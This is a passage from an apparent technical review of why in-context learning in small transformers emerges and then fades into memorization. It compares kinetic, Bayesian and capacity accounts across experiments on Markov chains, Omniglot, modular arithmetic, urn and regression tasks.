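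So widening the embedding weakened the general solution on Markov chains and strengthened it on Omniglot. One possible reason is that nanoGPT, the code that Park and colleagues adapted, makes the MLP four times as wide as the stream by default, so their sweep probably increased the MLP's storage as well as the room in the stream. Another is that the stream was never crowded on the Markov task, which has only ten symbols. The Omniglot task has 1,600 labels plus the images, which all have to fit into the same 64 numbers. If only the Omniglot network lacked room in the stream, extra width would relieve competition there and mostly speed up memorization on Markov chains. This explanation is untested.

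Park and colleagues also have some evidence that the stored tables are in the MLP. In an analysis they call preliminary, they converted the output weights of single neurons in the last MLP layer into probabilities for the next symbol and compared these with rows of the training tables. They could rebuild the tables this way after the network had returned to memorizing, but not while it was counting transitions. This result fits the idea that a wider MLP makes room for memorized tasks.

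### Depth

Adding layers should not ease competition for space in the residual stream, because all layers read from and write to the same stream. It does add MLP layers, which can store memorized data. If competition for the stream causes in-context learning (ICL) to fade, depth should make little difference. If storage limits memorization, deeper networks should lose ICL sooner.

In the Omniglot task, Singh and colleagues found no consistent effect of depth. The 18-layer network had a lower ICL peak than the 12-layer one, and ICL declined at roughly the same rate at every depth. This matches the prediction based on the stream and suggests that the 12-layer network already had enough storage for 1,600 labels. With two seeds per setting, though, a moderate trend in timing could be hard to see.

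In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) found that depth had a clear effect on transformers trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. Each task is a formula z = ax + by modulo 29 with its own pair (a, b), so there are 841 possible tasks. A sequence contains up to 32 worked examples from one task, and the network has to predict each z without being told a and b. The researchers trained transformers with two, four and six layers for 200,000 steps, all with a stream of width 512.

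With K = 256 training tasks, the six-layer network learned to solve new tasks and then lost much of that ability. The four-layer network could still solve new tasks at the end of training, and the two-layer network never learned to. With 512 tasks, the six-layer network kept the general solution. He and colleagues attribute the fading in the six-layer network to excessive capacity, which eventually let the memorizing circuits dominate. Capacity here means storage rather than room for two solutions to coexist, which should have made in-context learning last longer in the deeper network.

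However, the evidence that depth affects fading comes from one value of K, the number of tasks. Transience tends to occur only at intermediate values of K, where memorizing is possible but slow. If a smaller network can memorize fewer tasks, its range may be lower. The four-layer network might have shown the same rise and fall at 180 tasks, for example, which a sweep in powers of two would miss. It might also have lost the general solution with more training. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of the run, which would slow any remaining switch to memorizing.

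Depth also changed which general solution the network could use. According to He and colleagues, the two-layer network mostly used a shortcut they call ratio matching. If the context shows that (2, 3) gives 5, the network can double everything and infer that (4, 6) gives 10. This works only when the new input is a multiple of an earlier one. The four-layer network could also combine examples. If (1, 0) gives 7 and (0, 1) gives 2, then (3, 4) gives 3 × 7 + 4 × 2 = 29, which is 0 modulo 29. Combining examples works on far more inputs and reduces the loss further. Going from two layers to four therefore changes which solutions compete during training, as well as how much the network can store.

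He and colleagues also chose the learning rate and weight decay on the two-layer network, from four values of each, and used the same settings for the deeper ones. The weight decay, λ = 2.0 with AdamW, was strong enough that at the peak learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, decay alone would halve a weight in about 2,300 steps. The six-layer network still lost the general solution, whereas moderate decay preserved ICL in the 12-layer Omniglot network. The best decay for two layers may not suit six, and the experiment doesn't show whether a different value would have prevented the fading.

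### How size changes learning speed

A larger network usually learns faster at the same learning rate, even if the task doesn't require the extra capacity. Suppose a score is the sum of m terms, a₁h₁ + … + aₘhₘ, where each h is a fixed feature of size about 1 and each a is a trainable weight. In plain gradient descent with learning rate ε, each weight moves by ε times the error times its feature. The score therefore moves by about εm times the error, because the squared features sum to about m. With Adam, each weight moves by about ε regardless of the size of its gradient, so the score moves by about εm. In both cases, the score changes about m times as much as it would with one feature.

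Widening the network also changes its starting point. Park et al. and He et al. both draw most starting weights from a distribution with a spread of 0.02, whatever the width m. The sum of m random terms grows as √m, so wider layers start with larger random scores. The initial squared norm of an m × m weight matrix also grows as m². This matters for any comparison that involves norm pressure, because the norm affects how quickly some networks grok.

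The table gives these quantities for a single layer, relative to a width of 64.

| Width | Change in score per step | Size of starting scores | Squared norm of a square matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 128 | 2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 512 | 8 | 2.8 | 64 |

These ratios are for an isolated layer. In a whole transformer, the layers affect one another, so greater width could speed up memorization more than ICL, or less. In Nguyen and Reddy's account, the outcome depends on the ratio of the two learning times, so a change in width that doubled both speeds would leave the order unchanged, but one that sped up only memorization could stop ICL from forming.

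Park and colleagues found that the general solution appeared much later when they used learned position vectors instead of rotary encoding, which marks positions by rotating the vectors inside the attention heads. The switch hardly changed the number of weights, so a shift in timing after a change of architecture doesn't show that capacity is responsible.

Depth raises the same problem, because each added layer adds its output to the stream. He and colleagues compensate by dividing the starting weights of the last linear layer in each MLP by √(2d), where d is the depth. Those weights start with a spread of 0.01 at two layers and about 0.006 at six. The correction keeps the stream at a similar size, but it also gives deeper networks a different starting point.

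### What a clean capacity test would hold fixed

A clean test would vary the stream and the MLP separately, for example by trying all four combinations of streams of 64 and 256 with MLPs of 256 and 1,024. If the stream is the shared resource, ICL should last longer when only the stream grows. If the MLP is mainly storage for memorized tasks, ICL should fade sooner when only the MLP grows. The number and size of the attention heads should stay the same. In the default Omniglot network, 8 heads split a stream of 64, which normally gives each head 8 dimensions for comparing images. Quadrupling the stream gives each head 32, and a head with more dimensions may match images better for reasons unrelated to competition.

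Changing the width can also change how fast the network learns, so the researcher has to control for learning speed. Dividing a layer's output by its width, and adjusting the learning rate to match under plain gradient descent, keeps the change in score per step roughly constant. Training on the ICL-only and IWL-only data could then show how long each solution takes to form at each size when it has no competitor. If the ratio of the two times still changes with width, the kinetic account predicts a shift in the crossover, and only a shift beyond the predicted one is evidence of competition.

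Runs should continue until the flip score crosses 0.5, rather than stop after a fixed number of steps or a fixed amount of computation. Weight decay should be zero, since the same λ affects networks of different sizes differently. The test should use a fine grid of K values, so that a shift in the range where transience occurs isn't mistaken for transience disappearing.

Another experiment keeps the residual stream at 128 dimensions but changes how the layers share it. In one version, every layer can use all 128 dimensions. In the other, the attention heads copy labels through 64 dimensions and the MLP layers write only to the other 64, so copied and memorized labels never use the same space. If ICL lasts longer in the split stream while the learning times stay the same, competition for space is the likely cause of the fading. If ICL fades at the same rate in both versions, the benefit of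 width in the Omniglot networks probably came from something else, such as cleaner copying.

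## How the switch scales with the number of tasks, the context length and the amount of data

The number of tasks, K, can affect both whether a network learns the general solution and how long it keeps it. A network trained on fewer than a threshold number of tasks, K*, goes more or less straight to memorizing. The crossover time, which is how long the network keeps the general solution, only matters above this threshold.

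A single test at the end of training can't show whether a network never learned the general solution or learned it and then lost it. For example, a network trained on 100 tasks that has memorized all of them by step 100,000 could have learned the general solution by step 5,000 and lost it by step 50,000.

### A map over tasks and training time

Park and colleagues summarized their Markov-chain experiments in a map with K on one axis and training time on the other. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced the map and measured where its boundaries lie. They trained two-layer transformers of width 64 on sequences of up to 256 symbols and compared the outputs with ideal versions of Park and colleagues' four strategies. The strategies are to count either symbols or transitions in the context, and then either predict directly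 from those counts or use them to pick out a memorized table.

At almost every K, the network counted symbols first. Its path after that depended on K.

| Number of tasks | After symbol counting | With more training |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorization, based on symbols | Memorization, based on transitions |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Abrupt switch to counting transitions | Gradual switch to memorization |
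| Above about 7,000 | Abrupt switch to counting transitions | No switch expected |

The lower boundary, K*, is at about 94 tasks. Gibson and colleagues estimated the upper boundary, which they call K₂*, by extrapolation. Above K*, networks began counting transitions after about the same number of steps whatever the value of K, as the kinetic account predicts.

The result at a given K depends on the setup. At K = 64, the baseline network of Park and colleagues, which saw sequences of 512 symbols, learned to count transitions, while the networks in the newer study generally went straight to memorizing.

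### The threshold grows with the context length

To predict K*, Nguyen and Reddy separately measured how long ICL takes to form and how long memorization takes.

To measure the acquisition time, they drew new item-label pairs at every training step, so that the network had nothing to memorize. They recorded when ICL accuracy passed 95%, using about 100 seeds for each context length C. The median time grew in proportion to C, as their growth equations predict. A two-layer transformer gave the same result. A few seeds took far longer than the median.

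They used the accumulated error of the MLPs trained on their own as the memorization time. This error grew roughly as K^0.7, so doubling the number of pairs, K, made memorization take only about 1.6 times as long, even though each pair appeared half as often.

At the threshold, the two times are equal:

C ∝ (K*)^0.7, so K* ∝ C^(1/0.7) = C^1.43

With C = 100, the threshold is about 10,000 pairs. If C rises to 200, ICL takes twice as long to form. Memorization takes twice as long when there are about 2.7 times as many pairs, so the threshold rises to about 27,000.

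Nguyen and Reddy tested this by training transformers at many combinations of C and K. For each C, they fitted an S-shaped curve to ICL accuracy against K and took the threshold K* from the fit. The measured exponent was 1.41, close to the predicted 1.43. This is strong evidence because the prediction used an exponent measured in MLPs that never received a context, so nothing in it was tuned to the transformer's threshold.

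The result is also evidence that a storage limit doesn't cause this threshold. The MLP in their model memorizes using only the query, so the number of pairs it can store shouldn't depend on how many other items are in the context.

The exponent 0.7 was measured, and Nguyen and Reddy say they know of no theory that would have predicted it. Another kind of learner could have a different exponent. For example, the single layer described earlier, with mutually perpendicular items, takes time proportional to K, which would make K* proportional to C. The derivation also assumes that different items barely overlap. Nguyen and Reddy's items have 63 dimensions, and they expect the theory to fail if C becomes large enough, though they don't say how large.

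For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues derive an acquisition time that grows as C/log C, slightly slower than in proportion to the context length C. At the start of training, the second attention layer receives only a weak statistical hint about which earlier positions are useful. Position i contributes about 1/i to this hint, and these contributions add up to about log C over the sequence. The attention layer averages over all C positions, so the growth rate is about (log C)/C. Increasing C from 256 to 1,024 would therefore make acquisition take 3.2 times as long, compared with 4 times if it were proportional to C.

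They confirmed this in a simplified transformer and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP, both trained to predict only the last symbol. But they found that more elaborate optimizers and position encodings introduce effects that the theory leaves out. They measured K* and K₂* in networks that used AdamW and rotary encoding, so the law may not apply to those networks.

### Speed or storage

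Nguyen and Reddy concluded that memorization speed sets the threshold because their MLP's accumulated error had a finite total at every K from 500 to 50,000. A total that kept growing would have pointed to storage capacity. Training runs are finite, so this test depends on how the error curve would continue after the run ends. An error that falls as 1/t^1.1 has a finite total and one that falls as 1/t^0.9 does not, yet the two look very similar over a normal run. Nguyen and Reddy report near-perfect memorization only up to about 10,000 pairs. That covers the threshold at C = 100 but not the 27,000 pairs that the law gives for C = 200, so the case for speed at C = 200 rests on the shape of the curves.

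Gibson and colleagues tested the effect of speed more directly by changing how fast parts of their network learn. In one experiment, they scaled down the gradient for the first-layer attention that transition counting needs. The network could still compute the same functions, but it learned this part more slowly, and K* roughly doubled. In a second experiment, they fed the identity of the correct chain into the second MLP, and K* rose about tenfold. They ran four seeds of each experiment.

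The first experiment is the cleaner of the two because it leaves storage, program length and the loss of every predictor unchanged. Neither a storage limit nor the Bayesian formula would then explain a shift in K*, unless the formula's prior includes the learning speed of each part of the network. The second experiment speeds up memorization, but it also makes memorization easier, because the network no longer has to work out which chain it is seeing. An account based on complexity could explain that shift just as well.

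### Two outcomes near the threshold

Using about 250 seeds, Nguyen and Reddy found that networks with identical settings near K* either acquire ICL early or don't acquire it at all. Their histogram of acquisition times covers runs of up to about 450,000 steps at K = 9,666.

This happens because the MLP's accumulated error rises steadily at first and then levels off as memorization finishes. ICL forms when this total reaches the amount set by the starting value β₀. For example, suppose the total follows the curve 300·(1 − exp(−t/300)), which levels off at 300, with t in the same units as before and C = 100.

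| Starting value β₀ | Accumulated error needed | Time at which ICL forms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 152 | 212 |
| 0 | 251 | about 540 |
| −0.17 | 297 | about 1,390 |
| −0.2 | 306 | Never |

A network acquires ICL after time 1,000 only if β₀ is between about −0.14 and −0.18. Few random starts fall in this narrow range, so intermediate outcomes are rare.

Gibson and colleagues found the same pattern in Markov chains. They trained networks from 64 seeds at K = 94, and each network either learned to count transitions early or failed to learn this within 50,000 steps.

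An average over seeds may not match the score of any single network. If half the seeds reach 100% on a two-choice ICL test and the other half stay at 50%, the average is 75%.

The two groups are also hard to reconcile with the Bayesian formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, if it is taken literally. When the evidence for the two predictors is equal, the formula gives the same even mixture of their outputs for every seed, whereas the kinetic account predicts that some seeds will generalize and others will memorize. A Bayesian learner that picks one solution at random, with probabilities given by the evidence, would also produce two groups, but this would not by itself explain why the networks with ICL acquired it so early.

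### How the crossover time grows with K

The threshold results concern how networks acquire the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues give the most explicit law for how networks lose it, predicting that the crossover time grows faster than linearly with K.

The prediction comes from the crossover formula given earlier, t* = [Δκ/(γ·ΔL)]^(1/(1−p)). The exponent 1/(1−p) is greater than 1 because evidence grows more slowly than training time.

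The effect of K on the crossover time depends on both the complexity gap and the loss gap. The complexity gap grows roughly as K^q, because the memorizing program's length is roughly proportional to K. If the loss gap ΔL stayed constant, the crossover time would be proportional to K^(q/(1−p)), which grows faster than K only when p + q > 1. With p = q = 0.5, doubling K would double the crossover time. If the loss gap also shrank by 20%, the crossover time would grow by a factor of 3.1.

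The power in the law therefore varies. The loss gap matters especially at large K, where the two predictors become almost the same. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that the crossover time could then approach infinity, and the network would keep generalizing however long it trained.

They tested the prediction on the urn task. Each task is an urn with its own mix of eight ball types, and each sequence is 128 draws from one urn. The generalizing predictor counts the balls of each type and adds one to each count. The memorizing predictor infers which of the K training urns the draws came from. The runs lasted 100,000 steps for K up to 128, 2 million steps for K = 256 and 10 million steps for K = 512.

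The crossover time grew faster than K, and the predicted curve matched the early points well, but the last two crossovers came later than predicted. A storage limit is unlikely to have caused the delay, because the table for K = 512 urns holds about 3,600 numbers (seven free numbers per urn), while the network's single MLP layer has about 32,800 weights.

Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the delay to the learning-rate schedule. At a constant learning rate, their networks tended to level off partway to memorization, so for this test they decayed the rate as 1/√t. This brought the networks closer to the predicted path, but the benefit faded in long runs. It also depended on the length of the warm-up. In regression, it appeared with a warm-up of 500 steps but not with 5,000.

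### Whether kinetics predicts the same growth

Nguyen and Reddy don't work out how the crossover time depends on K, but their model suggests an answer. Suppose a larger K stretches the MLP's memorization curve in time without changing its shape, so that the time the MLP takes to reach any given level of memorization grows as K^0.7. Once ICL has formed, it slows the MLP further. The size of that slowdown depends only on the weight decay and on how much the MLP has memorized so far, so at each level of memorization it is the same for every K. The crossover time should therefore also grow as K^0.7, and doubling K would multiply it by 1.6.

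The learning-rate schedule in the urn experiment removes most of the apparent disagreement between the kinetic account and the Bayesian formula. With a constant learning rate, the kinetic account would have the crossover time grow more slowly than K, while the formula has it grow faster. When the rate falls as 1/√t, the total amount of learning after t steps grows only as √t. If memorizing K tasks requires a total proportional to K^0.7, then √t must be proportional to K^0.7, and t to K^1.4. Doubling K would then multiply the crossover time by about 2.6, so the kinetic account also predicts faster-than-proportional growth with this schedule.

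The superlinear curve therefore fits both accounts. A better test would plot the crossover against the sum of the learning rates over all steps, or keep the learning rate constant in settings where the network still crosses over. If the crossover grew roughly as K^0.7, the kinetic account would have predicted that growth without fitting anything to the crossovers. The exponent would first have to be re-estimated on the urn task, because 0.7 was measured on a different task with a different optimizer.

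Changing the batch size would also separate the Bayesian and kinetic accounts. Taken literally, the Bayesian account predicts a crossover after the same number of samples n whatever the batch size, so doubling the batch size would halve the number of steps. Under plain gradient descent, a larger batch makes each gradient less noisy but doesn't change its average size, so the kinetic account predicts about the same number of steps. The papers discussed here vary K and C but don't report this comparison. Wurgaft and colleagues also let γ absorb the effect of batch size, so their formula could fit either result unless they fixed γ beforehand.

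### How well the Bayesian formula fits overall

The crossover test covers one task with one set of dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula across many more settings, building 72 maps over K and training time for urn, regression and classification tasks with different context lengths, task dimensions and MLP widths.

The formula fit the networks' outputs about as well in the other two tasks as in regression. In classification, its predictions agreed with the network's 92% of the time on average. For urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97. In all three tasks, the formula's predicted share of memorization also had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the relative-distance score, which was not used in the fitting.

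These impressive numbers are less informative about the crossover itself, because most of each map lies well inside one of the two phases, where any formula that puts the boundary in roughly the right place will score well. K also doubles from one run to the next, so the maps locate the boundary in K only coarsely.

The formula fits at every context length C tested, from 16 to 64 examples in regression and from 128 to 384 items in classification. But each setting has its own fitted γ, p and q, so the fits show that the formula has the right shape at each length but don't predict how the crossover time changes with C. Nguyen and Reddy give a law for how K* depends on C, and a similar law for the crossover time would be useful.

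Wurgaft and colleagues' maps show that with K = 256 and K = 512 regression tasks, longer training moved the network closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, and it approached the memorizing predictor faster. This contradicts the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above a threshold number of tasks, longer training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. The relative-distance score was still rising after 100,000 steps, so a general solution that looks permanent may be fading very slowly.

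### An upper limit on memorization

Above K*, the network switches to memorizing later as K grows. Gibson and colleagues argue that for Markov chains there is also an upper limit, K₂*, above which it never switches.

They couldn't observe the limit directly, because the loss keeps falling slowly and a switch might always come later. Instead, they measured the interval between the moment a network began counting transitions and the moment its training loss fell below that of the ideal transition counter, which only a network that has memorized something can achieve. The interval grew as

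(K₂* − K)^(−2), with K₂* ≈ 7,000

plus a linear offset. Under this law, the interval becomes infinite as K approaches 7,000. Each point is the median of four seeds.

A second estimate came from the fraction of chains a network had memorized. This fraction fell steadily once K passed about 256, and a straight line through the data reached zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree fairly well, considering that both extrapolate beyond the runs.

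The loss criterion detects the beginning of the switch, so the interval differs slightly from the crossover time. A network that evenly mixes the two predictors already has a lower training loss than the transition counter alone, so the criterion should be met before the relative-distance score reaches 0.5.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit to how the network represents tasks. When their network memorizes, it condenses the context into a single vector that identifies the chain, and the second MLP turns this vector into the chain's table. In a simplified model of this mechanism, they varied the size of the vector and the depth of each MLP. The limit rose roughly exponentially with the size of the vector, up to about 100 dimensions. Removing a hidden layer from the second MLP lowered the limit tenfold, while changing the depth of the first made little difference.

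A rough count supports the idea of a limit on storage or decoding. Each table has 90 free numbers, so 7,000 tables hold 630,000. Based on the dimensions that Gibson and colleagues give, their transformer has about 91,000 weights. The tables contain as many numbers as the network has weights when K is about 1,000, so we would expect the fraction of memorized chains to be falling by then, and it was.

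This result supports a role for capacity that the threshold experiments had ruled out. In this task, speed seems to determine whether the network learns the general solution, and capacity whether it can ever stop using it. Capacity here means storage, and K₂* provides no evidence about whether two solutions compete for the same parts of the network.

The laws proposed so far predict quite different increases in the delay when K doubles. The table gives the growth factor under each law. The Bayesian row uses p = q = 0.5 and a constant loss gap, and the last row leaves out the linear offset.

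| Law | K from 500 to 1,000 | K from 2,000 to 4,000 | K from 3,000 to 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic, constant learning rate | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Kinetic, rate falling as 1/√t | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Bayesian | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper limit at 7,000 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 16 |

A storage limit makes the delay grow slowly with K at first and then very fast. The Bayesian formula can produce the same pattern if the loss gap shrinks quickly enough, but researchers can calculate that gap from the two predictors before training. Comparing the measured delays with that calculation, for values of K up to nearly 7,000, would show whether a storage limit is needed to explain them.

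### More classes or more drawings

Singh and colleagues could enlarge the Omniglot dataset by adding characters or by adding drawings of each character. They compared the two approaches with the total held at 256,000 image-label pairs. One dataset had 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each, and the other had 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each.

Adding characters worked much better than adding drawings of each character. With 12,800 characters, ICL reached a higher peak and then declined more gently. Increasing the number of drawings per character to 160 harmed ICL, lowering the peak and making the decline steeper, even though going from 10 to 15 to 20 drawings had raised the peak.

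Both datasets contain the same number of pairs, so the number of pairs can't be what controls how long ICL lasts. The number of characters seems to matter more. Singh and colleagues suggest this may be because each character appears less often when there are more of them, but adding characters also gives the network more labels to store. ICL was transient on both datasets, and the researchers didn't fit a scaling law to the curves.

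### Common and rare classes

Skewing a dataset changes how often each class appears but not the number of classes. Singh and colleagues drew classes from a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of a class is proportional to 1/rank^z. The exponent z sets the skew, and at z = 0 all classes are equally common.

For 1,600 classes, the skew has these effects:

| Zipf exponent | Share of the most common class | Share of all classes beyond the 100 most common |
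|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 94% |
| 1 | 13% | 35% |
| 2 | 61% | 0.6% |

With an exponent of 1, ICL peaked much later than with equal frequencies and then declined slowly. The network also did better on the in-weights test, so stopping training at the right time gave it some of both abilities. With an exponent of 2, ICL never appeared.

The kinetic account explains these results fairly naturally. With an exponent of 1, the network quickly memorizes the common classes, which removes many of the errors that drive ICL to form, so ICL forms more slowly. The rare classes still make up about a third of the data and take a long time to memorize, so ICL remains useful for longer. With an exponent of 2, memorizing 100 labels is enough to answer more than 99% of the queries, which leaves too little error for ICL to form.

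Nguyen and Reddy argue that if the data in their speed-or-storage test is skewed with an exponent of 1 or less, rare pairs that the network hasn't memorized dominate the loss, so the accumulated error can keep growing without limit. The test would then classify the network as limited by capacity, even if it had more than enough capacity for every label. That result therefore needs a follow-up in which the same MLP is trained on the same number of pairs with equal frequencies. If the accumulated error becomes finite, the skew caused the apparent capacity limit, and a larger network wouldn't remove it.

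## Changing what the data reward while the number of tasks stays fixed

Experimenters can change the examples while keeping the number of tasks or labels fixed. This can alter how much the later solution eventually reduces the loss, or how hard that solution is to learn. The Bayesian formula's predictions depend mainly on the loss reduction and the kinetic account's on the difficulty of learning, so an experiment that changes only one of these could distinguish the two explanations. In practice, most changes to the data affect both the loss reduction and the difficulty.

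### Identical drawings in the context

In the toy model of capacity competition, the offset μ makes ICL slightly worse than CIWL. If μ is zero, whichever strategy forms first stays. From this, Singh and colleagues inferred that ICL should last in a real network if it forms first and reaches a loss as low as CIWL's. ICL already formed first on their data, so they looked for why its final loss was higher.

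They suspected that the imperfect match between different drawings of the same character was responsible, since CIWL doesn't depend on that match, so they put an exact copy of the query into the context. Each character still had 20 drawings that shared one label, so the link CIWL stores was no easier to learn than before.

With this change, ICL persisted. In the two-layer network, accuracy on the flip test rose to 1 and stayed there, whereas in the ordinary run it fell to 0. Singh and colleagues repeated the test in the 12-layer network, making all three context drawings of the query's character exact copies of the query. The flip score showed no sign of falling. The comparison is weaker at this size because the ordinary 12-layer run also still had some ICL when training stopped.

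The toy model predicted this result before the experiment, which is better evidence than a fit to known results. But the other accounts can also explain it. In the Bayesian formula, the crossover time goes to infinity as the loss gap closes. In the kinetic account, an exact copy gives ICL a sharper match, which leaves less error to drive memorization. In the norm-pressure account, the reason could be that a head needs smaller weights to pick out an exact copy than an approximate one. So the experiment mainly shows that ICL fades in this task because of a small remaining disadvantage in loss.

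Shrinking the disadvantage without removing it would tell the toy model and the Bayesian formula apart. Suppose exact copies appear in only some sequences, so that the loss gap halves. With p = 0.5, the Bayesian crossover comes four times later. To see what the toy model predicts, take the shared lists as complete, ICL's own list at a fraction u of its target and CIWL's at a fraction v. The loss is then

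((1 − u)² + μ)(1 − v)² + αu²v²

The table gives the lowest loss over all values of u as CIWL forms, for α = 0.1.

| Share of CIWL formed, v | Loss with μ = 0.1 | Loss with μ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 20% | 0.068 | 0.036 |
| 40% | 0.051 | 0.033 |
| 60% | 0.045 | 0.037 |
| 80% | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With μ = 0.1, the loss keeps falling until CIWL is fully formed. With μ = 0.05, it falls until CIWL is about 35% formed, then must rise before reaching zero. Gradient descent would stop in that dip, with ICL still about 97% complete. For α = 0.1, this happens whenever μ is below about 0.076. The calculation leaves out the early phase, when all four lists change together, so it needs checking in simulation. If it holds, the toy model predicts a threshold for μ below which ICL never fades, whereas the Bayesian formula predicts that ICL fades later and later as μ shrinks.

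### Noise that hurts memory more than copying

In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) made memorization less accurate. (Bryan Chan led this paper, and Stephanie Chan led the 2022 Omniglot work.) The paper starts from a simple model with three parts. A memory stores a label distribution for each item, and a copier averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query. A gate chooses between the memory and the copier for each input, and training moves it towards whichever of them has had the lower loss on that input.

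The memory improves each time an item appears. The copier can't focus on one item perfectly, so labels of unrelated items leak into its answer and its loss has a floor. Their bounds show how this produces fading. Take ten labels, a context of eight pairs and items that carry their usual label 99.9% of the time. After an item has appeared j times, the memory's loss on it is about

0.010 + 4.5·log(j)/j

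If one of the eight pairs is unrelated to the query, the copier's loss is at least 0.028, and the memory's loss falls below that once an item has appeared about 1,900 times. If four are unrelated, the copier's minimum loss is 0.127, and the memory's loss falls below it after about 200 appearances. The gate therefore switches from copying to memory one item at a time, starting with the most common items.

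The model has no penalty on complexity or weights. The order in which the solutions appear depends on how many appearances the memory needs, so the model is closest to the kinetic account. The eventual switch comes from an asymptotic preference for one solution. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not settle the case where both solutions can reach the same loss.

The synthetic task has ten classes. Five common classes supply 90% of the queries, and five rare classes supply the rest. Each class has a prototype, which is a random direction in 64 dimensions. Each item is its class's prototype plus random noise, rescaled to length 1. The context holds a single item-label pair, which comes from the query's class 90% of the time. The network is a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer.

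To test for ICL, Chan and colleagues shifted the labels within the common group and within the rare group, so that only the context, not the stored labels, gives the right answers. They also trained two reference networks, one only on contexts that included the query's class, to measure how well ICL can do, and the other only on contexts without it, to measure how well IWL can do. They trained five seeds at each of several dataset sizes, from 64 sequences to about a million.

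In-context learning faded as the dataset grew when the noise was moderate, but it never faded when the noise was twice as strong.

| Noise per coordinate (standard deviation) | Typical length of the noise, with a prototype of length 1 | Error of an ideal memory choosing between two equally common classes | ICL on larger datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.02% | Fades |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 4% | Persists |

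The error column gives the calculated error for two perpendicular prototypes that the network has memorized exactly. The error is larger with ten classes, so at the higher noise level a network that relies on memory keeps making mistakes however long it trains. At the lower noise level, memory is nearly perfect even on sequences with useless context, where copying fails.

ICL lasted in the matched-drawings experiment because the variation was removed, whereas here it lasts because noise increased. The number of pairs in the context explains the difference. With a single pair, a network can copy the only label it sees without comparing items, so noise can't hurt ICL. With two or more pairs, it has to find the matching one. At a noise level of 0.4, two items of the same class have an expected overlap of 0.09, less than the typical 0.125 between random directions in 64 dimensions. Noise that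 strong would probably make ICL fail in a context of several pairs. In both experiments, the strategy with the lower final loss survives.

These results compare separate networks trained on datasets of different sizes, each for 50,000 steps, so they don't strictly show a network losing an ability it once had. Because the number of steps is fixed, each sequence appears about 25,000 times in training when the dataset has 64 sequences, but only between one and two times when it has a million. Chan and colleagues, however, followed individual runs step by step on Omniglot, with 20 common and 1,603 rare characters. ICL appeared on rare characters and then faded, and it never appeared on common ones. A rare character comes up about 200 times in 100,000 steps, while a common one comes up that often in about 200 steps.

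The main pattern doesn't depend on attention. When Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with a recurrent network, which reads the sequence one element at a time and has no attention heads, strong noise again stopped ICL from fading. The same happened in their three-part model. They also tried adding noise to the labels instead of the items. The network showed almost no ICL when there was little label noise, but with 10% of labels wrong, ICL lasted until the two reference networks' errors matched.

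One Omniglot result doesn't fit. With very strong image noise (a standard deviation of 1.0), the IWL reference network never did better than the ICL one, but the transformer still lost ICL as the dataset grew. Chan and colleagues call this their most surprising case. A hybrid strategy such as CIWL could account for it. The IWL reference network has to choose among 1,623 labels, because its contexts never contain the right one. The transformer usually sees the right label next to one other, so even with a poor memory it only has to choose between two. Neither reference network measures how well that strategy can do. Testing the same networks for CIWL would test this explanation.

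Noise is an imprecise way to distinguish the four accounts. It lowers the final accuracy of memorization and probably slows memorization too, and a network could keep ICL for either reason.

### Why the simple part of memorization looks like generalization

The puzzle is reversed in in-context regression, where networks temporarily come close to the ridge regression solution even though the data always reward memorizing. Turnbull and Simon explain this with kernel machines, whose features are fixed in advance.

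A kernel machine trained on K tasks converges toward the function with the lowest error on those tasks, which is the memorizing predictor, so ridge regression is never the target. The machine learns some parts of the target before others. Its kernel measures the similarity of two contexts, and for common kernels that similarity is a sum of powers of their dot product, with coefficients that shrink quickly as the power rises. A context of 16 pairs in eight dimensions, plus the new input, contains 152 numbers, which form about 3.5 million ordered products of three numbers and about 80 billion products of five. The higher powers contribute less to the similarity, and their contribution is spread over many more products. High-degree polynomials therefore have small eigenvalues, and the machine needs far more samples to learn them.

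The memorizing predictor contains only odd-degree polynomials, because its output changes sign when every x and y in the context changes sign. The degree-one piece is the average training task multiplied by the new input. The main degree-three piece multiplies each target yᵢ by its input xᵢ, sums these products over the context, and multiplies the sum by the new input. The sum estimates the task because yᵢxᵢ points on average in the direction of the true w. Pieces of degree five and above combine several of the yᵢxᵢ products.

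The amount of each piece in the predictor depends on cumulants, which are numbers that describe the distribution of the training tasks. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is. The fourth compares its tails with those of a normal distribution, and for a single variable with mean 0 and variance 1 it is the average fourth power minus 3. In Turnbull and Simon's theory, the full third cumulant first appears at degree five and the full fourth at degree seven. For a normal distribution, the cumulants beyond the second are zero. Ridge regression is the best predictor for normally distributed tasks, so it lacks the pieces that higher cumulants produce.

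The toy case from the start, with tasks w = 1 and w = −1, illustrates this. If the context is a single example at x = 1 with target y, and the noise variance is 0.25, the memorizing estimate of w is tanh(4y), a steep curve that levels off at 1 and −1. The best straight-line fit to that curve, over the data that these two tasks produce, is 0.8y, which is the same as the ridge regression estimate, y/1.25.

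A cubic term comes next. After the straight line has done what it can, the remaining correlation between w and y³ is

0.2 × (average of w⁴ − 3)

This is 0.2 times the fourth cumulant. It is zero for normally distributed tasks and −0.4 for tasks of 1 and −1, because their average fourth power is 1. The estimates for y = 0.4 move away from ridge regression as the learner adds terms:

| What the learner has fitted | Estimate of w at y = 0.4 |
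|---|---|
| Straight line (equal to ridge regression) | 0.32 |
| Straight line and cubic | 0.48 |
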